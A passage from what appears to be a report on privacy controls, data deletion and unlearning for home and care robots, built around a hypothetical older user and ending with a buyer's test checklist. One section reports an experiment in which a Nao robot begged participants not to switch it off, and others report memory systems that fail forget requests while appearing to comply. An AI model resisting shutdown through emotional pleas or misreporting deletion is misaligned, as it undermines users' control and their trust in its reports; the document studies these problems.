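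In the second part, participants could set α with a dial at any time. They left it unchanged during two thirds of the 192 trials, and changed it enough to notice the difference in only about 16%. In just over half of the trials, the average α was at or near 0.5, the dial's starting value. Perhaps participants liked an even split, but Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced them. They also suspect that using the dial while steering took too much mental effort.

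Ana will probably leave most settings alone too, so the starting values matter more than the range of choices. A manufacturer also can't take an untouched control as a sign that she is satisfied. If young adults in a laboratory find a dial too demanding mid-task, a person with memory problems needs something much simpler, such as a word or a large button.

This is compatible with Schneider and Kummert's finding that people trusted an exercise robot more when it chose for them. Choosing between unfamiliar exercises takes effort, and a wrong choice in a short session does little harm, so people may be glad to let the robot choose. The robot that chose for them was also learning their preferences. The finding doesn't suggest that they would have accepted a robot they couldn't refuse. Ana's robot could reasonably propose what to do, as long as she can say no at any point and it leaves more of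 the decision to her as the risk increases.

### When the robot objects

A control is of little use if people feel bad about using it. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people talk to a small humanoid robot called Nao and then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of them left it on, and the others took roughly twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no objection. Some explained that they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will.

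The robot's plea made people hesitate longest when it followed a businesslike conversation rather than a friendly one, perhaps because the outburst didn't fit the robot's earlier behaviour. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the problem just by giving the robot a neutral personality.

People may hesitate to switch off an agreeable robot even if it doesn't object. In an earlier experiment, *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues asked people to switch off a robot after playing a game with it. Participants hesitated for about 35 seconds if the robot had been clever and agreeable, and about 12 seconds if it had been neither.

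These people had known the robot for minutes. Ana may have lived with hers for a year, and Andriella and colleagues mention a care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robot seal. Knowing a robot for longer could make its plea more effective, or Ana might get used to the plea and ignore it. Neither experiment can show which would happen, because each lasted a single session.

The robot should obey a stop command without comment. For the other controls, it may mention a practical consequence once, after it has complied. For example, it may tell Ana, "That also turns off your four o'clock tablet reminder," because she can check this and may want to change it. It should not say, "But we were doing so well together," which gives her no information and makes it harder for her to say no next time.

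## Deleting data, user models and what was learned from them

When Ana forbids the ten o'clock reminder, the robot stops giving it but keeps a record of every time she accepted or refused it. If she then asks the robot to delete her reminder history, it can quickly clear the list on its screen, but her answers may already have reached two phones and the computers of the manufacturer and a supplier. They may also have helped train a model that every customer's robot uses.

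### Following one deletion request

The timetable below is invented, but a manufacturer could draw up a similar one for each kind of data. Ana makes her request on day 0, and the manufacturer keeps each backup for 35 days.

| Place | What it holds | What has to happen | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor buffer | The last 30 seconds of sound | The robot records over it | 1 minute |
| Robot storage | Log of Ana's replies | The robot deletes the entries | 5 minutes |
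| User model | Estimate that she accepts the reminder | The robot and the cloud delete the estimate | Day 1 |
| Phone apps | Copies of the log | Each app deletes its copy when it next connects | Usually day 1 |
| Cloud logs | Replies and times | The manufacturer deletes them | Day 7 |
| Extracted features | Numbers calculated from recordings, such as her pause before answering | The manufacturer deletes them | Day 7 |
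| Cloud backups | Earlier copies of the cloud data | The last backup with her data expires | Day 42 |
| Speech-recognition supplier | Recordings of her replies | The supplier deletes them on day 14, and its 30-day backups expire | Day 44 |
| Shared model | Weights trained on many users, including Ana | The manufacturer retrains the model without her data and replaces the old version | Day 60 |
| Backups of the shared model | The old version | The last backup expires | Day 95 |
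| Relatives' copies | Screenshots on her daughter's phone | Ana asks her daughter to delete them | No fixed date |

Deletion is complete on day 95, apart from the screenshots, which the manufacturer can't reach. Backups cause much of the delay. The last one that contains Ana's cloud logs dates from day 7, so it expires on day 42. The old shared model stays in use until day 60, so its last backup expires on day 95.

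The manufacturer has to answer Ana within a month, well before it has finished deleting her data. Its answer should list what it has deleted and give a date for everything else. If the robot announced "Deleted" after five minutes, that would be true only of the data stored on the robot. A regulator might also find 95 days too slow, which is a reason to design the system to keep fewer copies.

Deleted data can also come back. If the robot empties its log before the cloud does, the next synchronisation may copy the log back onto the robot. If a server fails on day 20 and the manufacturer restores a backup from day 5, Ana's cloud logs return with it. The manufacturer therefore needs to store a list of deletion requests apart from the backups and repeat those deletions after every restoration. For Ana's request, the list needs only her account number and the type and dates of the data.

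### The estimate left behind by the log

Ana accepted 18 of her 20 reminders, so the robot estimates her acceptance rate at 0.90. If the developer deletes all 20 log entries but leaves this estimate in the user model, Ana sees an empty list and the robot still treats her as someone who likes the reminder. The developer also has to delete the estimate and return the robot to the setting it uses for new customers.

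If she deletes only some of the entries, the robot has to recalculate. Say she removes a week when she had guests, in which she accepted three reminders and refused two:

(18 − 3) / (20 − 5) = 15 / 15 = 1.00

Deleting the week removes both refusals, so the robot becomes more confident that she wants the reminder. It should warn her of this before it deletes the data.

The robot can recalculate only if it still has the other 15 answers. Some systems update a running estimate after each answer and discard the answer itself. This protects privacy in one way, but nobody can then remove a single week, so the only remedy is to reset the estimate completely. A weekly tally of acceptances and refusals, without sound or exact times, would let Ana remove a week and would reveal much less than a full log.

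The ban on the ten o'clock reminder is also data about Ana. If the robot deleted the ban along with everything else, it would return to its standard settings and might start the reminder again. The robot should show her the bans separately and keep them unless she says otherwise.

### Notes written by a language model

A log has fixed fields, so a program can find every entry about a reminder. Robots that hold conversations may instead keep notes written by a language model, and one remark can appear in many of them. If Ana mentions her diagnosis at breakfast, it may be included that night in a summary of the day and a week later in a profile based on that summary.

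Commercial chatbots already have this problem, and *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three of them. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it repeated the fact in the next exchange. Copilot used a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories, because the fact was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete individual messages, but its replies to those messages still revealed the information. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

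Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents forget facts on request in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* They wrote 135 forget requests into 50 artificial conversations and made a second version of each conversation without the requests. A system could get credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered that fact in the second version. To pass, it also had to resist trick questions, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar facts.

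They tested six memory systems, and a language model that reread the whole conversation, with up to three underlying models. The best combination passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most combinations passed none. One wrong answer fails a request, but even on the simpler measure of whether the fact was gone, no memory system scored above 41%.

The systems failed in different ways. One could not delete anything, so it stored the request to forget as another memory. Another deleted things the user hadn't asked it to delete, including their street address. When users replaced an old fact with a new one, most systems gave the new one, but trick questions often revealed the old one. So if the robot tells Ana it has forgotten something, that is no evidence that it has.

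One remedy is to record which messages were in the language model's input when it wrote each note. If Ana deletes a message, the system also deletes every note written with that message in the input, and every note based on those notes. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, does this for conversations. It also gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages, because otherwise almost everything would depend on almost everything else.

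*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) applies the same idea through encryption. Its system, Linera, calculates the key for each note from the keys of everything the model was given when it wrote the note. Destroying the key to one message makes every note derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups that nobody has located.

To test Linera, researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write notes on them. They deleted the messages that contained the secrets, then searched the system as an attacker with all its files and current keys would. Linera left none of the secrets recoverable, while ordinary deletion left 70. Using a separate key for each item but no links between them left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied them into its notes.

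The price is that innocent notes disappear as well. If a note depends on *f* messages and the user deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the note survives is:

(1 − *p*)^*f*

Suppose Ana deletes 1% of her messages. A note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), while one based on 180 messages has about a 16% chance (0.99¹⁸⁰). In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions and reread earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time.

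Short notes therefore suit a robot that has to forget selectively. In tests with a smaller model, they also led to better answers than long summaries. The system can rewrite lost notes from the surviving messages, but only if it keeps those messages. After a 1% deletion, rewriting the notes restored the quality of its answers to the original level.

If Ana told the robot a fact twice and deletes only one of the messages, even Linera can't remove the fact. It also can't remove copies that someone made earlier. Developers also need to check the tools they build on. Ameur and colleagues found that the delete function of mem0, an open-source memory tool, writes the deleted text into a history table.

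### Making deletion easier by design

Data that never leave the robot are easier to delete because they are stored in fewer places. Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten made by the American company Embodied, analysed video of the child's face on the device and then deleted it. But according to Embodied's *Privacy Policy* (2023), the resulting measurements of facial expressions went to the cloud, where the company could keep them for 18 months.

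Short retention periods leave the same gap if they cover only recordings. Embodied's speech supplier deleted the audio right after transcribing it, but Embodied kept the transcripts for up to 18 months and its assessments of the child's progress for 36 months or longer. It could therefore still hold conclusions about a child after the recordings that might have shown them to be wrong were gone. A better rule for Ana's robot would be to delete each inference when the evidence for it is deleted, unless she or her therapist has a reason to keep it.

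What a robot learns from someone can be deleted if each person has a separate model. The manufacturer could train a general model on volunteers' data and give each robot a small add-on, called an adapter, that learns only from its own user. Deleting Ana's adapter removes what the robot learned from her, and the general model needs no change because it never had her data. However, the general model doesn't improve with use, so if Ana's speech is unusual, the next customer who speaks like her won't benefit from the months she spent correcting her robot.

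An adapter can still mix people's data. Ana's may have been trained on exercises during which her neighbour was talking. If the neighbour has the recordings of her voice deleted, the manufacturer has to retrain Ana's adapter without them, though this is much quicker than retraining the general model.

Encryption helps with copies that are hard to reach. If one key protects all Ana's cloud records, the manufacturer can destroy every copy of the key on day 7, and the backups become unreadable that day instead of expiring on day 42. Destroying the key doesn't affect the shared model or her daughter's screenshots, and it can't be undone.

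Embodied gave each family a recovery key and designed its system so that staff could read transcripts but couldn't tell which child they came from. It warned parents that if they lost the key or access to the app, it couldn't delete all their robot's data, because it wouldn't know which data were theirs. Unlike destroying a key, losing it left the transcripts readable until their retention period ended. A measure meant to protect children's privacy could therefore stop a parent from getting the data deleted. A printed copy of the key, or a deletion button on the robot, would reduce this risk.

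### Removing one person from a shared model

If a manufacturer has trained a shared model on Ana's sessions, it can be sure of removing their influence by training the model again from the start without them. For a large model, this is too expensive to do for every request. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper method called SISA that has the same effect:

1. Divide the training data into *S* separate parts.
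2. Train one model on each part, without letting it see the others.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by a vote.
4. To delete a record, remove it from its part and retrain only that model.

If the data is split into 20 equal parts, deleting one record means retraining on about 5% of it. Saving intermediate versions of the model during training reduces the work further, because the company can restart from the last version saved before the record was used in training.

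The saving depends on where the records are. If the manufacturer scatters Ana's 300 exercise sessions at random, nearly all 20 parts will contain some of them, and deleting them all means retraining nearly everything. It should put all of one person's data in the same part. Requests also add up. If 20 customers leave in the same month and their data are in randomly chosen parts, the expected number of parts to retrain is:

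20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

That is 64% of the full training work. Using more parts reduces the work for each request, but every model is trained on data from fewer people and may perform worse. The manufacturer also has to choose this method before training, so it can't be applied to a model that already exists.

Approximate unlearning adjusts a finished model's weights until it behaves as if it had forgotten something. Researchers have begun trying this on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) trains the model to fail on examples of an unwanted behaviour while keeping its performance on other tasks. It adjusts one part of the model at a time, first vision, then the link between vision and language, then action, because changing only one part can leave the behaviour in another.

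The table shows some of their results for the model OpenVLA-7B on data from real robots. Compression stores the model's numbers less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware.

| Method | Forgetting score | Tasks completed | Unsafe or forbidden actions | The same after 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, which simply pushes the model away from the unwanted examples | 93 | 40% | 5% | 16% |
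| NPO, a gentler method | 90 | 74% | 8% | 13% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 78% | 5% | 8% |

Gradient ascent scored as high as VLA-Forget on forgetting, but the robot then failed most of its tasks. All three methods lost some of their effect under compression, which suggests they had partly hidden the behaviour instead of removing it. Ranjan and Polyzou say their method does not formally guarantee erasure, and that repeated requests could gradually make the robot worse.

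The tests also differed from Ana's request because the researchers wanted to remove behaviours, such as taking the red cup when someone asks for the blue one, rather than the influence of one person's recordings. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also treats unlearning as a way to correct recurring faults. A robot can stop doing something it learned from Ana and still retain other things it learned from her.

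The most convincing check would compare the adjusted model with one retrained without the customer's data. Retraining for every request would make the adjustment unnecessary, but a company could make the comparison for a sample of requests. Until such tests exist for personal data in robots, a manufacturer that wants to promise deletion should keep identifiable customers' data out of its shared models, or divide the data from the start.

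### Forgetting on schedule

Ana shouldn't have to ask for every deletion, and a robot that records all day will run out of space unless it deletes some recordings. A developer could have it delete recordings that reach a certain age or that closely resemble others it is keeping.

Deleting recordings that resemble others saves space but is a poor way to protect privacy. In Ana's home, it would remove most recordings of ordinary breakfasts and keep the morning she fell, cried or had an unexpected visitor, because nothing else in the memory resembles it. She would most likely want those unusual recordings deleted. The robot should therefore apply privacy rules first, keeping the most sensitive data for the shortest time, and then use similarity only to choose what else to delete.

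### When deletion affects someone else

Suppose the robot recorded Ana and her neighbour singing together. Ana wants to keep the recording, and the neighbour wants it deleted. The robot could first try to remove the neighbour's voice and face. If that fails or ruins the recording, the neighbour's wish should normally prevail, because Ana chose to live with a robot and the neighbour didn't. An exception makes sense if Ana needs the recording as evidence, for example of a theft.

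The neighbour may not know where her data are. If a visitor asked Moxie to remember them, the robot stored measurements of their face and transcripts of their conversations in the child's account. Ana's robot should keep each visitor's data under a separate label so that it can delete them without searching Ana's whole account. It should also check its notes about Ana, which may contain what the neighbour said about her own family.

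A deletion request can also conflict with the need to keep evidence of an injury. Suppose Ana falls during an exercise and two days later asks for all her exercise data to be deleted. The law may allow the manufacturer to keep what it needs for a legal claim, but that doesn't require it to keep everything. The robot could save the data from ten minutes before the fall to five minutes after it, together with the exercise settings and software version. The manufacturer would delete the rest, tell Ana what it had kept and why, and set a date for reviewing whether it still needs the saved data. It shouldn't use that data for personalisation.

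The manufacturer may also have a reason to want the evidence deleted. If video normally expires after two days, a company could let the recording of the fall disappear and blame its privacy policy. The robot should stop that extract from being deleted automatically as soon as it detects a fall, and give Ana a copy before she decides about the rest.

People can also delete data by mistake. Ana might mean to delete one reminder but delete a year of exercise results that her therapist uses. A relative who has mistreated her could learn her code, or stand beside her while she gives the command. A short delay protects against both. The robot would immediately stop using the data and block everyone's access to it, but wait three days before deleting anything. Meanwhile, it would remind Ana privately on two mornings and notify a person she had chosen in advance. That person shouldn't be the only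 relative with access to her robot.

The delay makes every later date in the timetable three days later, so the last backup expires on day 98. The delay could also harm someone who wants her conversations deleted because a relative is reading them, so the block has to apply to relatives immediately. Ana should be able to skip the delay when she deletes a single conversation, because a mistake there would do her little harm.

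### Selling or returning the robot

If Ana sells her robot, its next owner could get a map of her home and data about her face and habits. A factory reset should delete all of this from the device, preferably by destroying the key that encrypts its storage. It should also disconnect the robot from Ana's account and her daughter's phone, so that neither woman can see into the buyer's living room. If the robot no longer starts, Ana needs a way to remove the storage or have a repairer destroy it.

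Resetting the device may not delete the cloud data. Embodied had a programme through which libraries lent out its robot, Moxie. Borrowers reset the robot before returning it, and Embodied checked with the library that they had. The reset kept their data from the next family, but Embodied kept the measurements of the child's face and its assessments of the child for 18 months, in case the family borrowed or bought a Moxie later. This is convenient for a family that wants to continue, but families should be able to choose when they reset the robot. The reset screen on Ana's robot could offer "Keep my data for a new robot" and "Delete everything", and explain what each option does to the cloud data.

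### When the company closes

In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn. Its Moxie robots depended on the company's servers, and families had perhaps only days' notice before the robots stopped working. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that some accounts of parents breaking the news to their children spread widely on TikTok.

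Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed the company's public messages and users' reactions online. They found that makers of social robots often plan carefully how users will bond with a robot, but give far less attention to how that bond will end. Without a planned ending, parents had to handle the technical problems, explain the loss and comfort their children. Cagiltay and colleagues recommend that companies design the ending too, so that users can detach gradually. People who post online may have been more upset than others, so the study can't show how a typical family reacted.

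The same lack of planning affected the data. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied promised to delete all personal data securely when it dissolved, but gave no date and named nobody who would check. It also told families that if someone bought the company, the buyer would receive their data and decide how to use them. Parents needed the parent app or their recovery key to have a child's data deleted. The app was about to stop working and no support staff would remain, so parents who hadn't acted before the shutdown might have had nobody to ask.

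Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run the robot from a computer at home. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, owners had to install an update before the company's servers closed at the end of January 2025, and could expect no support. Running the robot at home gives a family much more control over new data, but only if someone in the family can set it up. It does not affect data already on the company's servers.

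Moxie Robots, a company that says it has since acquired the rights to the robot, also says it has received none of the old data. Children therefore start again with a Moxie that doesn't remember them. This protects families who never agreed to deal with the new company, but a family that wanted its child's history back apparently has no way to get it. By contrast, when iRobot's Chinese manufacturing partner took over the vacuum-cleaner maker after bankruptcy proceedings, a separate company under US control was to hold customers' data, according to Android Authority's *What to expect next for your Roomba (and its data)* (2026). That limits who can use the data but doesn't delete them.

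*I don't Want You to Die* (2025) reports a survey of 72 people about the robot Moxie. The survey found nearly equal support for and opposition to continuing the service after the robot's maker closed. Some supporters wanted the developers to release a final update that would keep basic functions working indefinitely.

The manufacturer of Ana's robot should prepare to close while it still has staff and money. It could write and test a final update that keeps her reminders and stop command working offline. It could also encrypt her cloud data with a key held only by her robot and a person she trusts, so that a buyer couldn't read it. Before the servers shut down, it should let her export her data, check that the export opens, and only then delete the originals. An independent administrator could confirm the deletion after the company's staff have left.

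### What deletion costs the user

A user who deletes all her data also loses the robot's personalisation. Mannheim and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because storing less personal data protects privacy but limits the personalisation that is supposed to make robots useful to older people. Several developers they interviewed deleted data between sessions or tried to avoid personal information altogether. Others said that a robot has to recognise people and remember earlier conversations to treat them as individuals. One company director argued that a robot without face recognition can't be a social robot.

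A robot that connects to the internet but stores nothing about Ana might talk well about the news, but it wouldn't remember her from one day to the next. A robot that both connects and stores data about her can offer the most continuity, but it also carries the greatest privacy risk. Mannheim and colleagues derived these types from their interviews and didn't measure how much worse a robot becomes when it stores less, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

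Ana probably loses less by deleting data than an "all or nothing" design suggests. To choose tomorrow's exercise, the robot needs her current level and a few weeks of scores, not a year of video. With a separate model and selective deletion, she can remove its estimates of her mood and keep her exercise programme. The results with four-message notes also suggest that a system can remove individual remarks without losing most of the information it holds about a user, at least in written conversations.

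Some of the conflict remains, because Ana's therapist may need years of results to notice a slow decline, and a robot that discards old records can't recognise a pattern that returns every winter. Separate models also don't help with functions that improve by learning from many people, such as understanding the speech of someone who has had a stroke. Volunteers could provide data for these functions under a separate agreement, with a clear warning about how far the company can remove it later.

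Selective deletion can also be temporary. If Ana deletes the estimate of her memory, the robot will calculate a new one from next week's exercises unless she also forbids that inference. The robot should offer "Delete this" and "Delete this and don't work it out again" together.

Ana can make starting again easier by keeping a short page of preferences in her own words: how she likes to be addressed, which exercises hurt her knee, and when she wants to be left alone. She could give this page to a new robot on its first day without sharing any of the old recordings.

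## Testing whether a robot on the market delivers these controls

Before buying a robot for Ana, her daughter can read what its maker promises, but she can check very little of it. Privacy policies are the easiest evidence to get. In a 2021 article, three researchers scored the 2019 policies of eight consumer robot makers from 0 to 3 on each of the OECD's eight principles, for a maximum total of 24. A policy scored 0 if nothing in it supported a principle and 3 if the supporting text was detailed and explicit.

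| Maker | Collection limitation | Security safeguards | Individual participation | Total for all eight principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Anki | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Wonder Workshop | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| iRobot | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Reach Robotics | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| UBTECH | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| SoftBank | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Ecovacs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

No company scored 3 on individual participation, which covers the rights to see and challenge data. The better policies listed these rights for all customers, wherever they lived. Some others left customers to judge whether the company had broken its terms and then contact it. Companies scored worst on limits to data collection, mainly because customers had to accept everything or do without the robot.

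These eight were also among the more open companies. The researchers started with 15, but five had no public privacy policy and two had policies that covered only their websites. One of those two was Intuition Robotics, the maker of ElliQ.

### Why a good policy is weak evidence

The scores measure how clearly a company describes its practices. A company that describes deletion in detail but never carries it out could score 3, while one that deletes data promptly but mentions this in a single vague sentence would score 1.

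iRobot was the only company to score 3 on security, because it explained which encryption it used and when. In 2020, development versions of its Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes to train the company's AI. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, reports that hired workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures, and that some of them ended up in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and both iRobot and the labelling company said the sharing broke their contracts. These were test robots, so the policy for customers may not have covered them. But encryption wouldn't have prevented the leak anyway, because the labellers had to be able to see the pictures.

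The scores are also old. Reach Robotics has since gone into administration, and another company has taken over Anki's robots. A buyer needs the current documents for the particular robot.

### What four makers describe

The table covers 1X's humanoid NEO, Amazon's wheeled home robot Astro, the ElliQ tabletop companion for older adults, and UBTECH's small robot Wukong. "Ask" marks a point that a buyer should settle with the maker in writing.

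| | NEO | Astro | ElliQ | Wukong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | Chore schedule and robot's status, in the app | A drawing of the home map, in the app | Personal information, on request | A user's own data, with the account owner's help |
| Export | Copy on request, where the law gives a right to it | Ask | Ask about the format | Ask |
| Correct | On request, where the law gives a right to it | Room names and boundaries | Ask | Ask |
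| Switch off | Training on the owner's data; access to chosen rooms | Ask | Ask | "Intelligence Enhancement Mode" |
| Delete | On request, if 1X no longer needs the data | Ask | By asking the robot or the company | With the account owner's help; some data by cancelling the account |
| Remote operators can see in | Yes, in sessions the owner books | Ask | Ask | Ask |

### NEO and its remote operators

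NEO is 168 cm tall and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X planned to deliver the first robots to some American customers before the end of 2026. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) describes a memory that recalls earlier conversations and adapts the robot's replies over time, which makes NEO a personalised robot.

So far the 1X robot can do only basic tasks by itself. For anything harder, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who steers the robot from the United States with a virtual reality headset. The employee sees through the robot's cameras and hears through its microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Owners can also steer the robot from anywhere, so a relative with access to the account might be able to look around the home too.

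SMARTmania describes several safeguards that 1X has announced. The owner has to approve the employee's connection by voice or phone, even for a scheduled session. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while the employee is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and the owner can mark rooms that the robot must not enter.

Each safeguard covers less than a buyer might assume. Blurring Ana's face would still leave the letters on her table and her boxes of tablets visible. If she bans the robot from the bathroom, it can't clean there, even when no employee is connected. Her neighbour might walk in during a session and not know what the coloured lights mean. Fortune (2025) pointed out that even with the safeguards, NEO is still a walking robot with cameras.

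1X also uses each session to help train the AI model behind every NEO unless the owner opts out. Owners can do this at any time, and 1X promises that the robot will still work. People tend to leave settings alone, as they did with the dial in Collier and colleagues' experiment, so most homes will probably go on supplying data. Their owners may not want this. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports a poll of the site's WhatsApp followers in which only 48 of 870 were happy for the robot to learn from their homes, though people who answer such polls aren't a representative sample.

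Opting out late may not help much. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that training on someone's sensitive data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". Ana's daughter should therefore opt out before the first session.

1X also states that it doesn't use the data from household tasks to build a profile of the owner. This statement is about the data that trains the general model. The robot's memory is a separate function that, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*, keeps information to personalise the owner's experience. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first might conclude that the robot has no user model.

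Neither the launch announcement nor 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) explains how to view, correct or delete that memory. The policy, dated the day before the launch, covers the company's website, orders and job applicants. It doesn't mention the robot's cameras, microphones or memory, the same gap the researchers found at Intuition Robotics in 2019. It does list general rights to a copy, correction and deletion, "depending on where you live", but gives no retention periods.

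Customers accept this policy when they pay the $200 deposit. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), they see the robot's terms of sale only when they buy it. The deposit is refundable until 14 days after 1X invites them to order, so they should ask for the robot's own privacy notice before then. The pre-order terms also limit the robot to personal, domestic use, so a care home would need a different agreement.

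### Maps made by vacuums and Astro

A robot vacuum can learn the layout of a home and when people are out. In 2024 the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke reported on vacuums made by Ecovacs, the company that scored lowest in the 2021 comparison. They found that data from the robots stayed on the company's servers after customers deleted their accounts, as did the digital token that grants access to the robot. Someone who had sold a vacuum might have been able to use that token to spy on the buyer.

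Astro also makes maps. Amazon says the robot sends mapping information to the cloud, where the company stores it and uses it to provide and improve its services. The map contains no images or video. Owners can view a drawing of the map in the app, rename rooms and move their boundaries. Amazon also stores the information behind the drawing, so owners who view the drawing don't get a copy of that data. Moving a boundary corrects the map but doesn't delete any data.

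A button that deletes a robot's map may not delete its movement history or camera images, so buyers of any robot that makes maps should ask about each of the three separately.

### ElliQ and the scores behind a conversation

Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) improves on the 2019 website policy by covering the people who use the company's services. But using the robot counts as accepting the whole policy, so users still cannot agree to some parts and refuse others.

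In ElliQ, a tester can look specifically for health scoring. The Robot Report describes how the robot uses ordinary conversation to calculate scores for instrumental activities of daily living (IADL), such as shopping, cooking and managing money. Clinicians use these scores to judge how well someone can live independently. ElliQ can also use its camera to assess balance and the risk of falling. An owner who chats about what she cooked for dinner may not realise that her answer could affect a score. Intuition Robotics also has a screen for healthcare professionals, so she should ask who can see her results.

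Intuition Robotics' *California Consumer Privacy Rights* offers Californians disclosure and deletion of the personal information the company collects or maintains. On a plain reading, "maintain" covers a score the robot calculated, which California's legal right to deletion might leave out. An authorised agent can make the request, so in California Ana could ask her daughter to do it.

Intuition Robotics also says it complies with HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records. HIPAA gives patients the right to see their records and ask for changes, but no general right to have them deleted. California's privacy law exempts much of the health information that HIPAA protects. Someone who gets ElliQ through a health plan may therefore have a weaker claim to deletion than someone who buys it herself.

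### Robots that children use

Under UBTECH's *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy*, the account owner has to help other users who want to see or delete their data. That is reasonable if a parent owns the account and a seven-year-old talks to the robot. It works badly for a teenager, or for Ana if her daughter owns the account, because either of them may have to ask the person they want to keep something from. The owner can also clear some data by cancelling the account, but that is a drastic step for someone who wants to keep using the robot.

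A certificate can give parents somewhere to complain besides the manufacturer. Embodied, the maker of Moxie, displayed a seal from PRIVO, a company that certifies compliance with the US children's privacy rule, and had agreed to PRIVO's oversight and dispute procedure. If Embodied did not act on a deletion request, the parent could have complained to PRIVO, at least until Embodied closed.

### What US regulators found

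In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of indefinitely keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa voice assistant. Parents could ask Amazon to delete recordings, but it kept transcripts of them in some of its databases. A parent could have checked the list of recordings afterwards, found it empty and assumed everything was gone. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement also barred it from improving its products with voice data that customers had asked it to delete.

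In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. It alleged that Apitor had neither told parents nor asked their consent before children's location data went to another company in China. Families needed Apitor's free app to program the robots, and according to the FTC, Apitor had built a component from the other company into the app that collected the data. Apitor claimed in its privacy policies that it complied with the children's privacy rule.

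Someone who examined only the toy would have found nothing wrong, so a test has to include the phone app. The proposed settlement required Apitor to delete the data unless parents were notified and agreed to let the company keep it. The BayNet's *Apitor Robot Toys Tracking Location Data Without Consent* reports that the settlement's $500,000 penalty was suspended, so it is unlikely to worry other small toy makers much.

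Both cases were about data the products collected, and neither settled what a company must do with its inferences. Weak security can also defeat an owner's choices, even if the maker is honest. Fortune reported that a man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums.

### A checklist for buyers, care homes and regulators

The full test takes about three months, most of it spent waiting for the company to reply. The tester should use invented personal details, so that a failure exposes nothing private. In a care home, a member of staff should stand in for the resident.

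For the first two weeks, the tester uses the robot normally and tells it a few facts that it could not learn any other way, such as that her cousin Walter keeps a parrot, that she drinks only rooibos tea and that her left knee hurts. She records when she mentioned each fact, when a visitor spoke to the robot, and what the robot suggested each day.

| Test | What to do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
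| 1. Request the data | Ask in the app and in writing for all recordings, transcripts, user model entries and recipients | A complete answer arrives by the legal deadline, opens on an ordinary computer, and includes the invented facts and the conversations in the tester's notes |
| 2. Look for inferences | List what the robot seems to have concluded, and ask for each item and any known score by name. Correct one that is wrong | The company shows each inference with its date and source, or confirms in writing that it has none. The correction changes the robot's behaviour and is still there a week later |
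| 3. Forbid a behaviour | Choose something the robot does almost every day. Forbid it, restart the robot, and recreate the usual situation daily for a week | The behaviour never returns, and the robot's other functions still work |
| 4. Delete and query again | Delete one invented fact. Ask about it directly and indirectly the same day and a week later, then request the data again | The robot neither repeats the fact nor acts on it, and still knows the others. The new copy doesn't contain it, or the company gives a reason and an end date for every copy it keeps |
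| 5. Reset and sign in again | Reset the robot and set it up with a new account. Try to connect with the old phone, then sign in to the old account | The new account is empty and the old phone can't reach the robot. The old account contains only what the tester chose to keep |
| 6. Repeat as a second person | Someone who doesn't own the account repeats tests 1 to 4 before the reset | She can see, correct and delete her own data without the owner's help, but can't get the owner's data. Neither person's requests change the other's records |
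| 7. Check remote access, if the robot has it | Refuse one session and allow another, then ask for a record of both | Nobody connects during the refused session. The record shows who connected, when, and what the company saved |

In test 3, the tester should count how often the behaviour occurs before she forbids it. If the robot gives a certain reminder on one day in five, the chance that it would stay silent for a week anyway is:

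0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

A week without reminders proves little if the robot rarely gave them before the user turned them off. If it gave one on half of all days, a robot that ignored the change would have only a 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, chance of giving none all week. The tester should also make sure that the robot has its usual reasons to act. If she bans exercises when she has company, for example, someone has to visit during that week.

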